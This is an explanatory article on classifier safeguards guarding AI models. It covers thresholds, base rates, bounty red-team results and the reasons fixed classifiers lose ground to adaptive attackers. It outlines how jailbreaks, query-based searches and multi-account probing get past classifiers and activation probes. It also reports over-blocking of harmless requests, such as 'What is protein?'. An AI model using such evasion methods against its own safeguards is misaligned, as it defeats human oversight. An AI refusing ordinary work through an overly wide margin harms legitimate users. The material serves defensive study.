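# Classifier-based safeguards on AI models and why they may weaken over time

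## What is a classifier-based safeguard, and where does its boundary lie?

A classifier-based safeguard is a separate learned system that checks the requests users send to an AI model and the answers the model gives. It scores each one for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks or reroutes any that score above a threshold. Developers use these safeguards when they want to offer the public a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The guarded model keeps those abilities, and the classifier is meant to keep users from reaching them.

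Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses smaller AI systems as classifiers. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's fast first filter only checks whether a text touches on a high-harm topic such as biology, and that a classifier needing more compute then examines the texts that do.

### What a model can do, and what a user can get it to do

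The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. A classifier restricts access to these capabilities without changing them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, likewise describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Anthropic, for example, has released a single model under two names with different access. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available to a small number of trusted partners in defensive security.

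A user who gets past a safeguard may still not get the model's full capability. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test, first directly and then using each of two techniques that attackers had used against an earlier safeguard. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other. The difference between the techniques worried the researchers, who think attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

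A developer can put a safeguard around a model, in its behaviour, or in its knowledge. A classifier sits around the model and protects only the traffic that passes through it, so it does nothing against someone who runs a copy of the model's parameters elsewhere. However, a developer can replace a classifier without retraining the model it guards. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour so that it declines harmful requests, although it still has the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge after training, and filtering the training data keeps it out from the start. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering are weight-level safeguards, because the protection is in the model's parameters. Most developers of strong models combine several kinds of safeguard, so that one may work where another fails.

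### The path of one request

When a user asks Claude Fable 5.2 for help with a virology problem, classifiers score the request first. They run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. So text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

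If the request passes, the model starts to write and a classifier scores the answer as it grows. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how this worked in an earlier Anthropic system. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given only the part written so far. Write $t_1, \dots, t_k$ for the first $k$ tokens, $y = 1$ for a harmful answer and $\tau$ for the threshold. The system stops the answer at the first $k$ for which

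$$p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_k) > \tau.$$

By then the user has read the earlier tokens, and the system cannot take them back. Even when the classifier correctly flags an answer, stopping it a few seconds late can let the user read the harmful part. When Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break an early version of its safeguard (such authorised attempts are called red teaming), a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a complete break until the researchers traced it to this error.

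That early system had one classifier for requests and another that read answers on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. They also added a first stage that monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it refuse any queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries.

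What happens after a block depends on the topic. Fable 5.2 passes the virology question to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and tells the user, which is called a fallback. Requests for offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked with no fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for software developers, that if the classifier fires halfway through an answer, the partial text can stay and the weaker model continues from it. They also distinguish a classifier block from the guarded model's own refusal. Both reach a customer's software under the same label, and only another field, which is sometimes empty, identifies the classifier. An outside count of refusals based on that label therefore combines two different safeguards.

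### Where the line falls

A classifier produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. The threshold sets the boundary between what the system allows and what it blocks. A harmless request that the system blocks is a false positive, and a harmful one that it lets through is a miss. Unless the scores separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

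Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the request and answer classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while staying within those limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the false positive rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than the unguarded model's.

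Written rules define where the line should fall. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution and generates the classifier's training examples from them. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts uses into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day and criminals also do. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other widely available models can already find, and benign use includes debugging and applying patches. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also deliberately block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. This safety margin consists of probably harmless content that the developer blocks so that fewer harmful requests get through.

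The margin for Fable 5 was wide. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent the writer to a weaker model, though it got a normal answer a few days later.

The term "false positive" is ambiguous for dual-use work. Suppose a penetration tester with a client's written permission asks for a working exploit, and a classifier blocks the request. The request would have harmed nobody, but the block was correct under the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, so this block would not count. Two developers with equally good classifiers could publish quite different false-positive rates because they define that scope differently.

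A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how far past the boundary they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably works on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields detailed, specific answers. They focus on this kind because a novice attempting a long technical process needs help at nearly every step and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

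A rough calculation shows why breadth matters so much. In the researchers' test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a process had ten steps and an attacker had an independent 0.6 probability of getting detailed help with each, the chance of getting it for all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%. Independence is a generous assumption, as the researchers acknowledge of their own similar model, because a technique that works on one step may well work on the next.

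Defenders also have to account for adaptive attackers, who learn from each visible block and change their approach. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears.

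### Why rare harm limits how strict a threshold can be

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. The second rate is borrowed from the refusal figure that Cunningham and colleagues measured. Each day the classifier flags 95 harmful exchanges, misses 5, and flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct.

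The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.00001, so the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on $f$. A perfect catch rate would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.001%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reports the same result for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. With two intrusions a day among a million log records, even a detector that caught everything would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

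If the service tightens the threshold so that the classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.5%, it stops four more harmful exchanges a day and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues red-teamed was much stricter and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would mean 4.4 million refusals a day for this service.

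The harm a false flag does depends on what it triggers. Axelsson had in mind a single security officer who would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An automatic fallback needs no officer and still gives the user an answer, though from a weaker model, so a developer who uses one can set a wider margin than one who refuses outright or sends each flag to a person. Checks that run after the answer can tolerate even more false flags. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations after it had responded. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags, which would be far too many if each one interrupted a user, but these flags interrupt nobody, and each carries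 a priority score for human review.

Such low rates are also hard to verify. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found no false positives in three categories of harm. But each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct. Showing that a classifier's rate is below 0.05% requires testing it on several thousand harmless cases without an error.

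Misses are even harder to detect, because they don't appear in the count of flags. If attackers found a way to cut the catch rate in the example from 95% to 80%, daily flags would drop from about 5,095 to 5,080. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 70 from one day to the next.

### Four ways a safeguard can weaken

The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, because protection that is sufficient at launch may later become inadequate. "Weaker" can mean four things, which the table illustrates with invented figures for the service above.

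| What changes | Harmful exchanges let through per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Harm from each miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 5 | 5,000 | as before |
| More misses at the same threshold | 20 | 5,000 | as before |
| A looser threshold | 10 | 2,000 | as before |
| A narrower definition of what is restricted | 3 by the new rules, 43 by the old | 3,000 | as before |
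| A more capable guarded model | 5 | 5,000 | greater |

When a classifier misses more at the same threshold, the cause is a change in its inputs, called drift. Attackers may cause drift, or people may start to ask about new things in new words. It happens without any action by the developer, who may not notice it.

Developers loosen the threshold deliberately, usually to spare legitimate users. Outsiders can easily mistake this for an improvement, since a better classifier also blocks fewer harmless requests. Narrowing the definition of harmful requests adds to the confusion. Some requests that used to count as harmful drop out of the statistics, so the reported miss rate can stay at 5% while more of what once worried the developer gets through. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for Fable 5, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests.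 Anthropic said that the boundary had moved and that the classifier had become better at telling benign from dual-use questions, but the 85% figure does not show how much each change contributed.

If the guarded model becomes more capable, the risk can grow even when the classifier's error rates stay the same, because each miss gives attackers better help. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores how much a technique adds to the tools an attacker already has. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious because, by assumption, no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. The danger of a miss depends on how far the guarded model is ahead of whatever else an attacker can use, so it can grow or shrink while the classifier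 stays the same.

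## How are these classifiers built, and how well do they hold when tested?

Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers mostly on text that other language models wrote. Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted content. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and it restricts acquiring or purifying certain chemicals. The permitted list is meant to limit false positives, because a classifier trained only on restricted content would be likely to block a chemistry student's harmless questions.

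Next, a "helpful-only" model, meaning one that Anthropic has not trained to refuse, wrote requests covering every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers produced more examples through augmentation, which meant translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes don't alter the meaning, so each new version keeps the label of the original. For automated red teaming, they described known jailbreaks to the helpful-only model and asked it to invent new ones, including some that unfold over a long conversation. Finally, they added harmless requests from contractors and fine-tuned a Claude model on the whole set, meaning they continued training it on this one task.

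The answer classifier is the harder one to train, because it scores answers that are still growing, while its training labels describe complete ones. For an answer of $n$ tokens with label $y$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(t_1,\dots,t_n) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\bigl(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every prefix of the answer. At each prefix, the classifier predicts the probability $p$ that the full answer will be harmful. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) loss is $-\ln p$ if the answer is harmful and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is harmless. For a harmful answer, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Since every prefix counts, the total loss is lower the earlier the classifier predicts the outcome correctly. The first term is the ordinary language-model task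 of predicting the next token, and its weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly it keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too closely.

A single score above the threshold ends the answer, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. The researchers therefore wanted to train the classifier on this running maximum. But the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. To avoid this, they started with each token's own score and shifted gradually to the maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

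### The tests of 2025

In the first large test, reported in January 2025, the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got the model to answer all ten. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from roughly 3,200 to 7,400, which is why the total is usually given as "over 3,000 hours". Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a technique that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, so nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

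The grading was imperfect. The researchers had a helpful-only model answer each question, turned its answers into a checklist, and had another model count how many items each submission matched. A long, rambling answer could match more items simply because of its length, and the researchers think that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores imply. The choice of questions also mattered, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

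Most of the protection came from the classifiers. When the researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts, about 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the request classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% looks low for a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were often no longer harmful.

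This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. The researchers built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, more harmless training examples and new thresholds. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training augmentation, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

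Neither system supports a claim that combines these results. The system that people spent thousands of hours attacking refused nearly half of its traffic. The practical version was tested with automated attacks, and its constitution covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules of the first test, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, more than four times the figure people usually quote.

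In a public demonstration in February 2025, people tried to get past a system designed to block answers to chemical-weapons questions. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part over a week and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

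Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have investigated repeat offenders and patched the weakness. However, a real attacker would not be limited to a week.

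### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic turned to exchange classifiers, which read the request and the answer together, after later testing found two families of attack that got past the original request and answer classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the existing request classifier worked as an exchange classifier without special training. But it was a larger model than the old answer classifier, and running it over every answer increased the computation the safeguard needed by half.

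Putting a classifier that needs less compute in front, an arrangement called a cascade, reduces the total compute. A false positive at the first stage uses a little computing time but doesn't affect the user, so many are acceptable at that stage. In the researchers' two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The average compute per exchange was therefore about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of what the second classifier would use if it read everything. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that, so any large further saving had to come from there.

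Activation probes need far less computation than separate classifiers because they reuse numbers the guarded model already computes. As the model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A linear probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

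The researchers also had to change the loss. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. The original sum over prefixes pushes the classifier to say 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. For the probe, the researchers first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a block. If $\bar z_k$ is that average at token $k$, they then weight the penalty at each position by

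$$w_k = \frac{e^{\bar z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}}.$$

Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can score the opening of an answer as harmless with little penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets heavy weight, which suits a system where one false alarm ends the answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe's score therefore also makes up 55% of the verdict on the exchanges it escalates.

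### What the red-team counts can support

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in similar bounty programmes with eight target questions. They counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives their counts with 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events.

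| Design | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per thousand queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
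| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but it is based on only two events. A count of two is compatible with a true average from 0.24 to 7.2, and dividing that range by 226 thousand queries gives the interval in the table. To the precision shown, this interval contains the older design's entire interval, so the exchange classifier may be many times harder to break than the older design or no harder at all.

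The two rates are worth comparing directly, because overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equal. If both designs had the same true rate, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. Together, the three newer designs had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but the evidence for any one of them is much weaker.

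Even that calculation overstates what the results show, because queries are not independent trials. Someone who finds a weakness will usually keep working on it. The bounties and half of the questions also changed partway through the programme, and the designs did not all protect the same model.

Total hours can also be misleading, because a figure such as 3,000 hours includes the time of everyone who failed. Against the older design, red teamers found four attacks that got the model to answer every target question at half detail, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The single such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are probably more relevant than the total for a developer worried about one skilled and patient person.

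In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, no participant found a single attack that got the model to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system then went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, even when the answers needed only half the detail. This is the best result of the four, but it comes from the same kind of programme that had missed the universal jailbreaks in the previous system.

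Computing overhead and refusals fell much more clearly than weaknesses did. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also says the system's 0.05% refusal rate is an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That comparison is less solid because it uses the 0.38% rate measured in early 2025. The older design in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it.

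### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has tried a similar combination on cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for offensive hacking, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. Hacking is hard to classify because much of it is dual-use and it looks a bit like ordinary programming.

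Their cascade, unlike Anthropic's, has two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to the language model. The probe they selected had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash brought the error below that of either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide.

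The "overall error" is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as misses, because harmful requests are so rare. This is sensible for a product with an enormous number of users, but it means a classifier can miss many harmful requests and still score well. The selected probe and Flash each missed about 9% of plain, short attack requests. In conversations that became harmful over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

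Long inputs caused the most trouble. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short texts, because training on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. A basic probe that averages its score over the whole input then missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long inputs, because the harmful part hardly changed the average. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, and one probe that did this flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs.

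Google's results cast some doubt on Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool than a model's outputs because an attacker can't easily manipulate the model's internal representations. When Kramár and colleagues had another Gemini model disguise the attack requests, the selected probe missed 42% of them, about twice the share that Flash missed by reading the text. This isn't conclusive, because the two companies tested different subjects and Google's probes read only the request, but it suggests that reading activations gives no general protection against disguise. The researchers say their techniques do little against adaptive attackers, though their work informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

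### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. Astra keeps OpenAI's fast topic filter and slower second check. The filter covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and part of it reads Astra's activations. The second check is a model trained to reason about safety rules. It identifies the kind of threat an answer poses, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Vetted researchers can apply for looser settings.

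With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a further layer for higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers monitor Astra's activations as it writes, and if they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to resume or end it. Pausing addresses a weakness of the live scoring described earlier, which lets the user keep reading until the classifier is confident. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a harmless answer is slightly delayed rather than blocked. But activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one.

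OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying attacks on a benchmark of known software flaws. Automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations for them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and much of the company's internal red teaming had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary attackers can't see. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage had blocked them. Those criteria are based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability survives it, so the result doesn't rule out smaller breaches. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's rate per thousand queries, which measures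 something else.

The effect on legitimate users is easier to see. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In biology, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the same two models, the share of harmless requests that failed to get a proper answer rose from 1% to 4.7%. Both figures count the model's own refusals along with the classifiers' blocks, so they can't show how much the classifiers contributed.

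## Why does a fixed classifier lose ground to attackers who adapt?

Some drift in a classifier's inputs happens by chance. An outbreak might prompt thousands of harmless questions about a virus that barely appears in the training data. Attackers also cause drift by rewording their requests until the classifier stops blocking them.

Chance drift in a classifier's inputs may do little harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, points out that inputs can change measurably without any loss of performance. Attackers do more damage because they switch to the kinds of input the classifier misses. In the earlier example, 100 of a service's 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, and the classifier misses 5 of them. Suppose 95 of the 100 are in plain language and the classifier misses 1 of these, while the other 5 are in an unusual style and it misses 4. If every attacker switches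 to the unusual style, misses rise from 5 a day to 80. The unchanged classifier still catches 95% of the harmful exchanges in the old test data.

In general, if $q_i$ is the share of harmful requests of kind $i$ and $m_i$ is the classifier's miss rate on that kind, the overall miss rate is

$$M = \sum_i q_i\, m_i.$$

A test on old data measures $M$ with the old shares. Chance can shift the shares towards kinds that the classifier handles well or badly, but attackers shift them towards the kinds with the highest $m_i$, so accuracy on the old data stops predicting accuracy in use.

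According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal unless someone supplies the correct labels, which rarely arrive in real time in production. The paper proposes an alarm for changes in the distribution of a classifier's scores. In the example, though, attackers account for only one exchange in 100,000, so their switch would hardly affect that distribution.

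### The spam-filter game

Much of the theory comes from spam filtering. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described it as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter gives each word a score based on how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total is too high. The spammer can change words, but each change has a cost, because an altered advertisement sells less. If a message is over the threshold by $s$, and change $i$ costs $w_i$ and lowers the total by $\Delta_i$, the spammer looks for the set of changes $C$ that solves

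$$\min_C \sum_{i \in C} w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i \ge s,$$

and makes those changes only if they cost less than getting through is worth. The filter then gets its move. It works out which innocent-looking messages are probably altered spam, and blocks those too.

The researchers tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter built to anticipate the spammer's best move missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164. Chance drift did far less damage, since both filters did only marginally worse when the researchers trained them on one collection of email and tested them on another.

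The anticipating filter's success depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer plays the predicted strategy. The researchers also tested a version in which the spammer could only add words and both sides kept responding to each other, and the game never settled. Innocent-looking words became suspicious once the spammer used them heavily, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again.

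*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assumes an attacker with much less information, who doesn't know how the filter works and can only send test messages and see which ones it blocks. The attacker wants to get a message through with little more alteration than necessary. For filters that add up word scores, the paper proves that an attacker can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes count equally. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of words. The attacker can do this without reconstructing the whole filter, a much harder task because even finding out whether a particular word matters can be computationally intractable.

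In experiments on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the search took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use. More than half of the completed searches came within 17% of the minimum cost. The search failed to start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

Lowd and Meek's proofs don't apply to classifiers built from language models, which do much more than add up word scores. The filters they studied also stayed the same throughout the attacker's search. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still help after the developer retrains it.

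### Ten tries instead of one

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji measured how much stronger a defence looks in a fixed test than in an adaptive one in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026). They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. In the fixed test, they tried each request once, with a prompt written in advance. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts and revised its approach based on the replies, with up to ten tries per request.

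The researchers compared three defences that need no training. A self-reminder is an instruction to the model to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting marks the user's message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence combines versions of both, then has the model reread its answer in a separate context and withhold the answer if it looks harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

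| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, up to ten tries | Llama, fixed test | Llama, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The layered defence performed best in every column, but on Qwen its failure rate more than quadrupled when the attacker could try again. The fixed test could also mislead someone choosing a defence. On Llama it showed almost no difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, yet the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting about twice as often as the self-reminder. The layered defence also made the models refuse more harmless questions that were written to look harmful, with refusals rising from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

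None of these defences is a separately trained classifier, and the models are far weaker than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI protect. The gap may therefore be quite different in size for a system like Anthropic's.

### Four premises

The argument that a fixed classifier loses ground has four premises: the defender builds the classifier before attackers choose their attacks, every block or answer gives the attacker information, many people can reuse an attack that worked for one person, and the training data cover only part of what people can write.

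A developer who commits to a classifier first is at a disadvantage because attackers can study it before they act. But the developer can try to predict their moves, as was done with the anticipating spam filter. Anthropic similarly rewrites training examples in the style of known jailbreaks. A developer can also change the classifier later, though attackers may respond quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three companies that used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the company running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

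An attacker learns from a block only that the attempt failed, but Lowd and Meek's attacker needed only such yes-or-no results. To test how much the model's replies help an attacker, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the Qwen test on 100 requests with the replies hidden. Against the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 41 requests without the replies and 48 with them, compared with 11 in the fixed test. Most of the gain came from trying again, and the difference between 41 and 48 could easily be due to chance. However, the attacker was a small model with ten tries, so the experiment can't show how much a patient expert would learn from the replies.

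Probing a classifier takes many queries, so developers can make it harder by limiting queries. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers with 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively. The attack used accounts exempt from bans, and according to the paper, ordinary accounts would probably have been banned.

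Suppose a service closes an account after 50 blocked requests. An attacker whose search triggered 500,000 blocks would use up 10,000 accounts, which is more than most individuals could obtain, though an organisation might manage it. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when the company bans an account in such a network, a new one replaces it. That network used its accounts to copy Claude's abilities, with requests that could look harmless individually. Accounts that kept triggering a weapons classifier would be easier to spot.

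Developers can also look for related requests across accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that judging similar queries as a group cut the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. But they also found that attacks adapted to this defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

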